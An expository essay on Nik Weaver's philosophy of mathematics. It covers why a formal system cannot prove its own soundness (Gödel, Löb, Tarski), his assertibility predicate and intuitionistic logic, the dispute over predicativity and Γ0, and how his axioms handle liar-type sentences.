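# Nik Weaver on truth, assertibility and whether a formal system can vouch for itself

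## Why a formal reasoner cannot certify its own reasoning

Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, has argued since 2009 that a reasoner cannot express trust in its own reasoning with the concept of truth and should use assertibility instead. A sentence is assertible if there is a rationally compelling argument for it, inside or outside any particular formal system. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), Weaver showed that a formal system with a symbol for assertibility can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. It cannot prove that they are all true, for reasons that go back to Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Martin Löb.

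### Proofs as numbers

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. A mechanical procedure must be able to tell whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of sentences that a computer could check, and a theorem is the last line of such a list. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers. PA has a few axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. It also has the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Most ordinary reasoning about whole numbers can be carried out in PA.

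The vocabulary of PA has no terms for sentences or proofs, so Gödel coded them as numbers. Each symbol is assigned a number, and a little number theory then packs any string of numbers into a single number, so that every sentence and every proof has its own Gödel number. "This list of sentences is a proof of that sentence" becomes a relation between two numbers, of the same general kind as "is divisible by" but far more complicated. For a formal system S, Prov A is the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of A in S". When S proves A, S also proves Prov A, because checking the proof is a calculation that can be carried out in S. The difficulty lies in the reverse step, from Prov A to A.

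### What a system cannot prove about itself

To trust S is to believe that whatever S proves is so. In the language of S this belief comes out as the soundness scheme, with one sentence for each A:

Prov A → A

The consistency of S is a special case of the scheme. When A is the false sentence 0 = 1, the scheme gives "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". S can refute 0 = 1, so this instance amounts to "S does not prove 0 = 1". This means that S is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

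Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove even this one instance. His argument starts from a sentence G for which S proves

G ↔ ¬Prov G

Suppose S proved G. Then S would also prove Prov G, by checking the proof, and ¬Prov G, because G is equivalent to ¬Prov G, so S would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it does not prove G, which is what G amounts to. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside S, so S proves "if S is consistent, then G". If S also proved its own consistency, it would prove G and therefore be inconsistent.

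Löb's theorem (1955) settles the rest of the scheme. It states that S proves Prov A → A only when S already proves A, so the instances of soundness that S can prove give no new information. The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose S proves Prov A → A but does not prove A. Then adding ¬A to S as an axiom gives a consistent system R. Since R proves both Prov A → A and ¬A, it proves ¬Prov A, which means that S does not prove A. R also proves that if S does not prove A, then S together with ¬A is consistent. So R proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out because R is consistent.

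All this concerns formal provability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the second theorem leaves open whether a conclusive argument from outside a system can show that the system is consistent, and for many systems one can. A familiar argument for PA is that its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules lead from truths to truths, so every theorem is true, and 0 = 1, being false, is not a theorem. A person can find this argument entirely convincing, but no proof in PA can reproduce it.

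### A machine and its assistant

Weaver's first example of the problems this causes is lightly adapted from a 2013 manuscript by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on AI systems that modify themselves. A machine M reasons within S and may perform a certain action once it has verified a certain sentence A. To work faster, M builds an assistant, M′, only to find proofs. M knows that M′ also reasons within S. M′ then reports that it has found a proof of A.

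M still cannot act, because the report establishes only that A is provable in S, and M needs A itself. To infer A from its provability, M would need Prov A → A, which it does not have in general. So M has to get the proof from M′ and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

If M′ has a proof of A, then A is a theorem of S, and so, trivially, is Prov A → A. But M would still have to find a proof of that conditional, and the obvious way to find one is to prove A first.

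In the interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, Weaver told Luke Muehlhauser about an engineer who has a program work out a tedious proof that a spaceship will not blow up. The program reports success. The engineer has proved that the program works correctly but still does not know that the ship will not blow up. Weaver calls such cases paradoxes only in the sense that they are highly counterintuitive, since they contain no contradiction.

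M could be given the soundness scheme for S as extra axioms, which would let it trust any assistant that reasons within S. But M would then reason within a stronger system, S plus the new axioms, and Löb's theorem applies to that system too, so M still could not trust an assistant as strong as itself. A smaller change leaves the axioms alone and lets M act on a proof of Prov A just as it would on a proof of A. Weaver grants that this solves the problem with the assistant, but he gives other cases in which it fails.

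### Why the word "true" does not help

People who trust PA usually do so because they think its theorems are true, so the natural next step is to give M a truth predicate, a symbol T that applies to the Gödel numbers of sentences. A single sentence, "every theorem of S is true", would then replace the infinite list of soundness statements. M could try to prove this sentence by induction on the length of proofs, showing that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth.

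Tarski set the condition that a predicate has to meet to count as truth for a language. For every sentence A of that language,

T(A) ↔ A

This is the T-scheme. In the standard example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. M needs the left-to-right half, which would let it infer A from "A is true".

The liar paradox stands in the way. In its usual form it concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true", and the word "this" can make the whole thing look like a verbal trick. Weaver (2017), in *The Liar Paradox Is a Real Problem*, does without the word. He defines an operation on strings of symbols, which he calls quining because it resembles a construction of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. To quine a string, replace every occurrence of the symbol # in it by the whole string in quotation marks. Quining ab#c gives ab'ab#c'c. Now let L be the following sentence (a shortened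 version of Weaver's), where "untrue" applies to anything that is not a true sentence, gibberish included:

> The result of quining 'The result of quining # is untrue.' is untrue.

The quining that L describes produces L, letter for letter. So L is true if and only if L is untrue. L contains no demonstrative phrase such as "this sentence".

Many technically minded people have a quick answer: L is meaningless. A meaningless string is not true, but neither does it make any claim, so nobody can go on to complain that its claim has turned out correct. Weaver cites the physicist Luboš Motl and the logician Arnon Avron for versions of this view, and his reply to it is the best thing in the paper. Let s be the name of L that one gets by putting L in quotation marks. Let t be the description "the result of quining 'The result of quining # is untrue.'" Both s and t stand for the same string. Anyone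 who calls L meaningless accepts that

s is untrue.

Now put t in place of s. This is the kind of step that leads from "17 is prime" to "15 + 2 is prime", and all of mathematics depends on it. The outcome is

t is untrue.

That is L, so the defender of the quick answer has asserted one sentence as plainly correct and must dismiss another of the same form as meaningless, though the two differ only in which name they use for the same string.

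Anyone who accepts a ban on some substitutions has to specify which ones. Weaver describes an arithmetical term containing a number n. Its value is the Gödel number of "2 + 2 = 4" when n is prime, and of a sentence stating that this very term does not code a true sentence when n is composite. The sentence "this term does not code a true sentence" is false for n = 7 but a liar sentence for n = 8, so no simple rule about the form of sentences will separate the two.

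The same construction works inside arithmetic. We add the symbol T to PA and suppose that the T-scheme holds for every sentence of the enlarged language.

1. Let Q be the arithmetical version of quining: given the Gödel number n of a formula φ(x), it returns the Gödel number of φ(n).
2. Let n be the Gödel number of the formula ¬T(Q(x)). Then Q(n) is the Gödel number of the sentence ¬T(Q(n)). Call this number k.
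3. By the T-scheme for that sentence, T(k) ↔ ¬T(Q(n)).
4. Since Q(n) = k, substitution gives T(k) ↔ ¬T(k), a contradiction.

This is Tarski's undefinability theorem. No consistent system with this much arithmetic has a predicate that satisfies the T-scheme for all the system's own sentences. Gödel had found a version of the theorem while working towards his incompleteness theorems. Q is an ordinary computable function, so we cannot exclude it without giving up arithmetic.

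Weaver's substitution argument rules out one escape. He treats others, such as making truth depend on the speaker's situation or changing the logic, much more briefly, writing that people have investigated them thoroughly and that they all have serious problems. The main problem is that the vocabulary of the solution tends to allow a new liar sentence, such as "This sentence is not true in any situation". He is summarizing a large literature here more than making an argument. But it hardly matters for M which escape is best. Suppose M adopts a truth predicate that covers only sentences in the old language, without T. This is consistent, and with suitable axioms for T it lets M prove that every theorem of S is true. But M's own proofs may now use T, and the predicate does not cover sentences that contain T. A predicate of the kind Saul Kripke devised, which applies to some of the sentences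 that contain it, does no better. As Weaver points out, Löb's theorem implies that no consistent enlargement of S, by truth or by anything else, can pass in general from "the enlarged system proves A" to A. He concludes that truth makes sense only locally, for one language at a time.

### Reasoning without excluded middle

Assertibility is supposed to have no such boundaries, and Weaver holds that reasoning about it calls for intuitionistic logic. This logic, which grew out of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer's work from 1907 onwards, requires a proof of a statement before one can assert it. To assert "A or B", one needs a proof of A or a proof of B. The law of excluded middle, "A or not A", then becomes the claim that every mathematical question has an answer one can prove, and Brouwer saw no reason to assume that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic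 Logic*, he thought the law came from finite cases and that people had extended it to infinite ones without justification. One can settle whether 91 is prime by trying a finite number of possible divisors, and 7 works. But a search for a hundred 9s in a row in the digits of π will find such a run if there is one and go on for ever if there is not, so being able to search does not entitle anyone to assert "there is such a run or there is not".

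Negation also changes. The formula ¬A ("not A") is short for A → ⊥, where ⊥ is a fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1, so to prove ¬A is to show that A leads to a contradiction. Likewise, to prove ¬¬A is to show that ¬A leads to a contradiction. A implies ¬¬A, because A and ¬A together are contradictory. The converse does not hold in general, because a proof that nobody will ever refute A need not give a proof of A.

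Excluded middle is the clearest illustration of why an intuitionist cannot always remove a double negation. Suppose ¬(A or ¬A). Then A is impossible, since A would give "A or ¬A". So ¬A. But ¬A also gives "A or ¬A", a contradiction. This proves ¬¬(A or ¬A) for any A, by steps an intuitionist accepts. If double negations could always be removed, excluded middle would follow for every A. Weaver keeps excluded middle as an axiom for ordinary sentences of arithmetic and withholds it only from sentences that involve assertibility.

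Switching to intuitionistic logic does not by itself solve M's problem, because Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem hold for intuitionistic systems too. The short proof of Löb's theorem given above is not intuitionistically valid, since it eliminates a double negation in passing from "S together with ¬A is inconsistent" to "S proves A", but other proofs avoid this step. The T-scheme also still leads to a contradiction. Take a liar sentence L, with L ↔ ¬T(L), and assume L. Then ¬T(L), but also T(L) by the T-scheme, which is a contradiction, so ¬L. Now T(L) would give L, which is already refuted, so ¬T(L), which is equivalent to L. This proves both L and ¬L without using excluded middle. In either logic, then, a notion that applies to all the sentences of its own language has to give up some part of the T-scheme.

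## Why Weaver treats truth as local and proof as open-ended

Weaver's choice of intuitionistic logic for assertibility goes back to his earlier work on sets. In *Mathematical conceptualism* (2005) he argued that mathematicians should give up standard set theory as their foundation, because the sets it describes do not exist.

### Sets that someone has to build

In mathematics, a set is an abstract object outside space and time, so a set of pigeons cannot be overhead the way a flock can. Even the set whose only member is a certain pigeon is distinct from that pigeon. Weaver thinks people believe in such objects because they take a figure of speech literally, as if they had heard talk of the average taxpayer and concluded that there was such a person. Mathematicians can keep the word "set" if they specify what stands in for one. For instance, an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s can stand in for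 a set of natural numbers. The primes become 001101010001..., with a 1 in places 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, counting from 0.

If sets have to be constructed, the constructions must not be circular. Henri Poincaré, Bertrand Russell and Hermann Weyl had already held this view, called predicativism, on which one must build sets up from below and never define them by reference to a totality that contains them. Weaver's version, conceptualism, starts from a broader test. A construction is legitimate if we can form a completely clear idea of carrying it out, even if only in a universe unlike ours. This admits some infinite constructions. Weaver (2009), in *Axiomatizing mathematical conceptualism in third order arithmetic*, borrows an example from Davies. A machine writes down the number 1, builds a copy of itself half the size and twice as fast, and hands the copy the number 2. The copy does the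 same with 2, and so on. All the natural numbers then appear on paper in a finite time and space.

The power set axiom, which states that every set has a power set, the set of all its subsets, fails the test. For the natural numbers, this would be the set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and nobody has a clear idea of what it would mean to produce all of those one after another. Weaver also finds the axiom circular. Suppose we list the sentences of a language in which we can talk about all sets of numbers, and let S be the set of positions of the true sentences. To find out whether a sentence is true, we may have to consider every set of numbers. So we apparently cannot build S until all sets of numbers, including S itself, are available.

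A set theorist can reply that, by a standard theorem, the real numbers can be arranged in a transfinite sequence and so produced one at a time. Weaver answers that the theorem's proof uses the power set axiom. His answer defeats the reply but does not refute the axiom, because someone who thinks that sets exist whether or not anyone could construct them has no reason to accept conceivability as the test.

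Weaver chooses the logic for a domain according to whether we could, in principle, check all its members one by one. If we could, every statement about the domain is true or false, and classical logic applies. Arithmetic is like this if infinite searches are conceivable. If we can recognize members but could never survey them all, the domain is open-ended and its logic is intuitionistic. For example, we can recognize a sequence of 0s and 1s when we are given one, even without a set of all such sequences. A statement about all sets of numbers may have no settled truth value, because there is no settled collection of such sets.

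In *Predicativity beyond Γ0*, Weaver argues that excluded middle has to fail somewhere in the language used to define S. If every sentence of that language were definitely true or not true, one could go through the natural numbers, keep those whose corresponding sentence is true, and so construct S after all.

### The dispute over Γ0

Logicians use ordinals to measure how much a predicativist can prove. Ordinals are the lengths of orderings along which induction works. Suppose a property holds of an item whenever it holds of all the earlier items. Induction works along an ordering if every such property holds of every item in it. The natural numbers in their usual order have length ω. Adding one more item after all of them gives length ω + 1, and putting all the even numbers before all the odd ones gives ω + ω. The longer the orderings for which someone can prove that induction works, the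 stronger that person's methods. In the 1960s Solomon Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently concluded that a predicativist can prove this for every ordinal below one called Γ0, but not for Γ0 itself.

The predicativist moves to stronger systems by trusting her own earlier reasoning. If she trusts a formal system, she should accept that whatever it proves holds, and she can add a form of the soundness scheme for it as new axioms. That gives a stronger system, which she has as much reason to trust. She can repeat this step, combine all the systems so far into one, and continue, indexing each system by an ordinal. Georg Kreisel proposed that she may move to the system with index a only after she has proved, in a system she already has, that a is an ordinal. Feferman showed that under this restriction she can get arbitrarily close to Γ0 but never reach it.

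Weaver thinks Kreisel's rule allows the predicativist too much. The predicativist has proved that induction along a works for sets. To conclude that the system with index a is sound, she needs induction for the property "the system with this index is sound", and for a predicativist a property need not determine a set. Weaver adds that if the predicativist may take this step for each particular a, she should also be able to accept the general statement that, for every ordinal a, everything provable in the system with index a holds. From that she can prove that Γ0 is an ordinal. She reaches Γ0 through a sequence of smaller ordinals, using the same argument at each step, and it is hard to see why someone who accepts ordinary induction could not draw the conclusion for all of them at once.

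Kreisel answered a similar point by writing that the general statement involves the concept of predicative proof, which has no place in predicative mathematics. Weaver replies with a parody in which, by the same reasoning, a predicativist could not accept the general principle that B follows from A and A → B.

Other logicians put the defence better, on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics. Bill Tait pointed out that every deduction in a system can be valid under some conception even if the general statement that they are all valid is not (quoted in Weaver 2006, *Feferman-Schutte*). Aatu Koskensilta made the related point that the analysis requires only that a predicativist who accepts *a* as an ordinal can in fact accept the soundness statements for the system with that index, not that she can accept this claim about herself (quoted in another 2006 message by Weaver, also headed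 *Feferman-Schutte*). Feferman wrote a detailed critique too, which Weaver (2005) announced in *Solomon Feferman's response to "Predicativity beyond Gamma_0"*. According to another message on the list, *Weaver's error?*, Feferman noted that one could raise Weaver's objection automatically against any formal analysis of a very general kind.

Tait and Koskensilta describe a coherent possibility, and Weaver allows that a reasoner might have some special limitation of this sort. He objects that nobody has said what the limitation is, since she can state and reason about I(a), the claim that a is an ordinal. His demand for an explanation seems fair to me, but it is awkward for his later work, which relies on a similar distinction. There he lets a reasoner pass from □A to A in particular cases while refusing the general implication □A → A. He can point to a difference, since the implication concerns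 all possible proofs, including those that use it, while each system in Feferman's sequence is fixed in advance.

Weaver's own proposal stacks truth predicates of Tarski's limited kind one above another. He claims that this takes a predicativist past Γ0 to a much larger number called the small Veblen ordinal, and further. Most logicians were not persuaded, or not interested. Koskensilta (2006), in *Nik Weaver's conceptualism and the correctness of the Schütte-Feferman analysis*, described the reaction on the list as "general indifference". Harvey Friedman, quoted by Weaver (2005) in *Friedman on predicativity*, reported widespread doubt that predicativity is clear enough for any definitive analysis. But Avron (2024), in *Poincaré–Weyl's predicativity*, has since joined Weaver in rejecting the limit, and reaches Γ0 and much bigger ordinals with a predicative set theory instead of truth predicates.

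### Why no rulebook covers every proof

Intuitionists already regarded truth as open-ended, because nobody can search through the infinitely many possible proofs of a sentence. But they usually assumed that one can always decide whether a given argument is a proof. Weaver denies this in *Constructive truth and circularity* (2009). A computer can check any proof within one formal system, but he is concerned with valid proof in general, whether or not it is carried out in a formal system.

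His main evidence is that accepting one formal system can justify accepting a stronger one. Someone who accepts Heyting arithmetic, the intuitionistic counterpart of PA, can also accept the statement that it is consistent. Adding that statement gives a stronger system, whose consistency is equally acceptable, and so on into the transfinite. Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939 and Feferman in 1962. According to *In memoriam Solomon Feferman*, Feferman showed that if one adds a strong enough soundness principle at each step and chooses a suitable path through the ordinals, the resulting systems together settle every sentence of arithmetic. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because no mechanical procedure can find such a path. How far one can extend the sequence depends on which orderings really are ordinals, and there is no general method for deciding that.

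The logician A. S. Troelstra had argued that we can always decide whether a construction proves A, because if we are in doubt whether it does, then it does not prove A for us. Weaver objects that this assumes we can always decide whether we are in doubt. He adds that the same argument would imply that we can always decide whether a phrase defines a number, which is impossible. If we could, we could go through all ten-word phrases and find out which numbers they define. Then "the smallest natural number not constructively definable in ten words" would define a number in ten words, which is a contradiction.

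Troelstra's position is stronger than this suggests, because if a proof has to be convincing, a derivation in a system that nobody has reason to trust is not yet a proof, even if the system happens to be sound. In *Truth and the liar paradox*, Weaver (2011) accepts that one must be able to recognize any genuine proof as a proof, but he denies that one can always recognize when an argument is not a proof. Similarly, one can confirm that a computer program halts by running it until it does, but there is no general way to confirm that a program will run forever.

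He supports this with a puzzle. Let A be a sentence which says that a certain text p does not prove A, and let p be the text "By inspection, this text is not a proof of A". If p proved A, then A would be false and p would have proved a falsehood, so we want to say that p does not prove A. Suppose that inspection can always settle whether a text proves a given sentence. Then inspection shows that p is not a proof of A, which is what p states. This makes p a good argument for A, which is a contradiction.

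Weaver calls valid proof a "heuristic" concept. The idea is close to the philosopher Michael Dummett's earlier notion of an indefinitely extensible concept, where any definite collection of instances can be used to produce a further instance. In *The concept of a set*, Weaver (2009) says that Dummett seems to require an explicit recipe for the new instance and to assume that one can always decide whether something falls under the concept, while he himself requires neither. He does not count the sets of natural numbers as heuristic, although no collection we could survey includes them all, because what it takes to be a set of numbers never changes. The condition for falling under a heuristic concept, by contrast, is itself unsettled. For example, a new axiom partly determines what will count as a proof.

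At that time Weaver wanted a logic for heuristic concepts even weaker than intuitionistic logic, one without the rule that everything follows from a contradiction. He has since returned to intuitionistic logic. In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) credits Dummett with the thesis that intuitionistic logic is the right logic for indefinitely extensible concepts, and he describes classical truth as indefinitely extensible.

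### Defining truth without already having it

Truth can be defined for a single well-defined language. In arithmetic, the definition starts with equations between numbers and works up to longer sentences step by step. For example, "A and B" is true if A is true and B is true. Tarski and Robert Vaught extended this method to any language whose variables range over a set. According to Tarski, these all count as definitions of truth because they satisfy the T-scheme, which requires T(A) ↔ A to hold for every sentence A of the language.

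Weaver thinks this answer is circular, because "holds" is another word for "is true". A single instance, such as the one about snow, causes no trouble, but the general statement "for every sentence A, A is true if and only if A" does, because the letter A is first used to refer to a sentence and at the end to assert one. "There is a sentence A such that A" is ungrammatical for the same reason. Writing "such that A is true" fixes the grammar but requires a truth predicate that covers more than the language in question.

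Tarski knew of the difficulty and asked instead that each instance be provable in some background system. Weaver replies that the separate instances do not imply general laws, such as the law that B is true whenever A and A → B are true. Any proof uses only finitely many instances, and those are compatible with an exception elsewhere. Yet the usual argument that PA is consistent needs this law to show that the rules of PA never lead from truths to a falsehood.

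A logician working with one language can add the law as an axiom, as Weaver does in *Predicativity beyond Γ0*. He objects to the attempt to say in general what a truth predicate is, not to the use of particular truth predicates. The method of Tarski and Vaught does not supply a general account either. Its theorem covers all languages with a set as their domain, but it has to be stated in a language whose variables range over all sets, and it does not apply to that language.

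Two well-known constructions extend truth beyond a single language. Tarski's gives a series of truth predicates, each of which applies to sentences containing only earlier ones. Kripke's has one truth predicate, which applies to few sentences at first and to more in stages as they acquire truth values. Weaver considers a sentence that says it is not true at any level of Tarski's series, and another that says it does not become true at any stage of Kripke's construction. We can prove both in a language rich enough to express them, but neither construction lets us call the sentence about it true, so a wider truth predicate is always possible.

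The natural conclusion is that there is no widest truth predicate. I think Weaver's best point is that a defender of the hierarchies cannot even state this conclusion in classical terms.

To define a partial truth predicate, we would have to say that T(A) → A holds for every A, and using "holds" this way again requires a truth predicate for everything.

Assertibility is meant to fill the gap. Weaver's definition is that T is a truth predicate for a language if, for every sentence A of the language,

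□(T(A) ↔ A)

Here A only ever refers to a sentence, so the grammatical problem disappears. The definition also allows truth to be classical. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that all even numbers above two are sums of two primes. We can define the conjecture to be true exactly when they are, without having a proof either way, because only the equivalence has to be assertible. Truth is local in the sense that, unlike assertibility, it can't cover every sentence at once. If some T met the condition for every sentence, the liar sentence would make a contradiction assertible.

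The repair looks much like Tarski's own, with "assertible" in place of "provable in the background system", so it needs an answer to the complaint about separate instances. In *Truth and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) answers that if each of a set of sentences has a proof, one can combine the proofs, even infinitely many of them, into a single proof of the generalization. No formal system can combine infinitely many of its own finite proofs this way, but a conceptualist who accepts infinite constructions has some justification for doing so.

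Assertibility may not be definite enough for the role Weaver gives it. He rejected a universal definition of truth partly because sentences about truth have no settled meaning until "true" has been defined. In 2011 he avoided the parallel problem for provability by treating it as objective and independent of how we characterize it. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier account, in which our axioms help fix the meaning of valid proof.

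### Where the foundational view stands now

Weaver's book *Constructive Countablism* (2025) brings together his work on sets and his work on truth. *An approach to topology via lattices of names* (Torres-Valverde, 2026) describes the book's position as a middle course between finitists, who hold that every set in every possible world is finite, and Cantorians, who hold that some possible worlds contain uncountable sets. Weaver's countabilism allows worlds with infinite sets but none with uncountable ones. A list of names now serves as a set, and two lists count as the same set if they name the same objects. His argument is still that infinite totalities and infinitely long computations are conceivable, though he acknowledges that he has no "knock-down argument".

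Torres-Valverde prefers finitism, arguing that mathematics should primarily model our own world, which is locally finite for most purposes, even if some possible world contains infinite sets. Someone who agrees may lose Weaver's ground for using classical logic in arithmetic, and with it the infinite combination of proofs. Proof is open-ended either way. Weaver argued in 2009 that this holds even for someone who believes in the full universe of sets, since for any axioms about sets, one can go on to assert that there is a cardinal larger than all those the axioms prove to exist.

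## The axioms of assertibility and what they do to the liar paradox

If no formal system contains every valid proof, no list of axioms can determine exactly which sentences are assertible. But some laws should hold no matter how many more proofs are accepted, and Weaver has been proposing such laws since 2009. He first called assertibility "constructive truth", then "provability" in 2011, and has used "assertibility" since 2013, including in the title of his 2015 book, *Truth And Assertibility*.

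### Six laws

In 2013 Weaver gave six laws for use with arithmetic. The sentences A and B in these laws may contain □, so the laws also cover sentences about assertibility.

| Law | In words |
|---|---|
| □(A or B) ↔ (□A or □B) | "A or B" is assertible exactly when at least one of the two is. |
| □(A and B) ↔ (□A and □B) | "A and B" is assertible exactly when both are. |
| (for some n, □A(n)) → □(for some n, A(n)) | If A(n) is assertible for a particular number n, then "some number has property A" is assertible. |
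| □(for all n, A(n)) ↔ (for all n, □A(n)) | "Every number has property A" is assertible exactly when each separate case is. |
| □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | If A → B and A are both assertible, so is B. |
| A → □A | Capture: if A, then A is assertible. |

Weaver (2011), in *The Semantic Conception of Proof*, derives these laws from an account of proof. In his account, a proof is a text that compels a rational reader to accept its conclusion, and □A means that such a text exists for A. A proof of "A or B" must prove A or prove B, and a proof of "A and B" must prove both. A proof of A → B combined with a proof of A gives a proof of B.

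The law for "some" holds in only one direction. A proof that some number has a property may consist only of a method for finding the number and an argument that the method works. Anyone who then uses the method to find the number is relying on the proof being sound, which the axioms are not supposed to assume.

The law for "all" needs a strong assumption about the size of proofs. Weaver requires a proof of "for all n, A(n)" to be a single argument that covers every case, and he gives a good example of why a method for generating the separate arguments isn't enough. A program can take any positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, calculate aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ, and print a verification that they differ. They always do, by Fermat's last theorem, so the program never fails, but nobody would accept it as a proof of the theorem. The step from "each A(n) is assertible" to "'for all n,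 A(n)' is assertible" therefore depends on combining infinitely many proofs into one. Weaver allows this by letting proofs be as large as any set, which is enough for the natural numbers. On this view, the program's complete, infinite output would prove Fermat's last theorem.

### Why A gives □A but □A does not give A

Weaver's argument for capture is that a proof must be recognizable as a proof. Someone who has not realized that an argument establishes A has not yet been given a compelling reason to accept A. So any proof of A also establishes □A, the statement that A has a proof.

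This is plausible when "A" just means that we have a proof of A. But in the 2013 system A can be an ordinary sentence of arithmetic, and Weaver accepts excluded middle for those sentences. Either Goldbach's conjecture holds or it does not, so by capture either the conjecture or its negation is assertible, and the same goes for every other sentence of arithmetic. We have no reason to think that people could find a convincing argument one way or the other in every case. The claim is reasonable if infinite proofs are allowed, since checking every even number would settle the conjecture, but then assertibility depends on what a reasoner who can finish infinitely long checks would accept.

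In 2025 Weaver suggested a more general defence of capture, saying that it "might be defensible" as a version of Michael Dummett's principle K, which holds that if a statement is true, it must be possible in principle to know that it is. He also offers a picture of mathematics in which mathematical objects come into being as we adopt stronger axioms, so that no statement is true until we have axioms that prove it. That picture fits badly with classical arithmetic, because it suggests that Goldbach's conjecture may currently be neither true nor false. I think infinite proofs are the better defence of capture for arithmetic.

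Release is the converse, □A → A. Weaver objects that accepting this law means vouching for every proof, including proofs that use the law itself. Release looks even safer than capture, since a compelling argument for A ought to be a good reason to believe A, but to prove it we would need a way to turn any proof of □A into a proof of A. Suppose q is a proof that p proves A. The obvious method is to throw away q and keep p, but this works only if p really does prove A, and we can't count on that in general unless we already know that proofs such as q are reliable.

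Weaver (2010), in *Intuitionism and the Liar Paradox*, compares release with an axiom stating that PA *together with the axiom itself* is consistent. Someone who accepts PA can safely add an axiom stating that PA alone is consistent, but adding the self-referential axiom makes the system inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem.

Some readers objected that every rule of logic is circular in this way. We infer "A or B" from A, and the proof of A may already have used that rule. Weaver answers by replacing "proof" with a nonsense word, "wixle", and testing whether the rule still holds. Whatever wixles are, if A has one, then at least one of A and B has one. Release fails this test, because a wixle of "there is a wixle of A" need not lead to a wixle of A. Strictly speaking, capture fails too, since it depends on proofs being recognizable. But people with a faulty standard of proof could still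 recognize whatever met their standard, so capture, unlike release, doesn't presuppose that proofs are sound.

Weaver objected in 2011 to defining proof so that only arguments with true conclusions count. He argued that this definition would require a truth predicate for sentences about proof, and that those sentences have no settled meaning until we have said what a proof is.

In some settings he does allow release as a rule, which lets us conclude A once we have proved □A. This requires us to trust only the proof we have just given. We may not apply the rule to an assumption, because then we could assume □A, derive A, and so prove □A → A. In 2025 Weaver added that even the rule becomes circular as a global principle.

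### A sentence that denies its own assertibility

The construction behind the classical liar also gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible":

L ↔ ¬□L

1. Suppose L.
2. Then ¬□L, by the equivalence.
3. But capture gives □L.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so ¬L.
5. By capture again, □¬L.

Refuting L does not let us conclude that L is not assertible, which is what L states, because the axioms give no way to get from ¬L to ¬□L. We have a compelling argument against L, but to conclude that there is no compelling argument for it, we would have to know that compelling arguments never conflict. The most we can prove is □L → □⊥, which means that if L were assertible as well as ¬L, a contradiction would be assertible.

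Adding release, □L → L, would produce a contradiction. Together with ¬L it gives ¬□L, which is equivalent to L, so we would have proved both L and ¬L. Release would cause trouble even if we gave up capture. Combined with the equivalence of L and ¬□L, it gives □L → ¬□L, so ¬□L, and therefore L. Since we have just proved L, we can hardly deny that it is assertible, and this contradicts ¬□L.

Excluded middle does slightly less damage. It gives us □L or ¬□L. If □L, then □⊥ follows, as we have just seen. If ¬□L, then L follows, which contradicts step 4, and capture gives □⊥ again. So anyone who reasons classically about L has to affirm that a contradiction is assertible, and the release rule then yields the contradiction itself.

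Weaver calls a sentence weakly false if it implies □⊥. Every false sentence is weakly false, by capture, but the converse fails. Let N be equivalent to □¬N, so that N states that its own negation is assertible. If N holds, then so does □¬N, and capture gives □N, so □⊥ follows and N is weakly false. If ¬N holds, then capture gives □¬N, which is equivalent to N, a contradiction, so ¬N is false. If weak falsity were the same as falsity, N and ¬N would both be false, and the paradox would return.

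### Refuting the claim that no falsehood is assertible

Most people would want to add one more axiom, ¬□⊥, which states that there is no compelling argument for a contradiction. Weaver's laws refute it. Suppose ¬□⊥. Since □L implies □⊥, it follows that ¬□L, which is equivalent to L. But we have already proved ¬L. Therefore

¬¬□⊥

Weaver found this result in 2009 and concluded that our only hope of reasoning consistently is to avoid principles that would let us deduce that our reasoning is consistent. We can informally resolve to reject any new method of proof that leads to a contradiction. But if we turned that resolution into an axiom that let us infer ¬□⊥, we could prove L and so contradict ourselves. In 2025 he interpreted ¬¬□⊥ to mean that "we cannot rule out the possibility that ⊥ is assertible", and he takes this as the reason for not adopting release.

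That reading understates the result, though it is a fair reading of a double negation in intuitionistic logic. PA cannot prove its own consistency either, but it does not refute it, and someone who trusts PA can add its consistency as a new axiom. Adding ¬□⊥ to Weaver's laws, however, produces a contradiction.

Artemov and Protopopescu (2014), in *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic*, accept capture and hold that no falsehood is known. They write KA for "A is known", meaning that one has verified that A has a proof. Capture holds because one can always check a proof, and doing so verifies that the proof exists. Like Weaver, they reject release, but their reason is that one can verify that a proof exists without having it. Most mathematicians, for example, know Fermat's last theorem on the authority of experts and couldn't produce a proof. Similarly, some cryptographic protocols convince a verifier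 that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it.

They adopt KA → ¬¬A in place of release, which means that what is known cannot be false. Given capture, this axiom is equivalent to ¬K⊥. They also have a weaker logic of belief that omits the axiom and so allows false beliefs, such as Europeans' former belief that all swans were white.

The logic with ¬K⊥ is consistent only because its language has no sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not known". If we added one, the derivation above would work with K in place of □, and ¬K⊥ would lead to a contradiction. A reasoner who can do arithmetic and has a predicate for knowledge can always form such a sentence, so Weaver cannot keep ¬□⊥ in this way.

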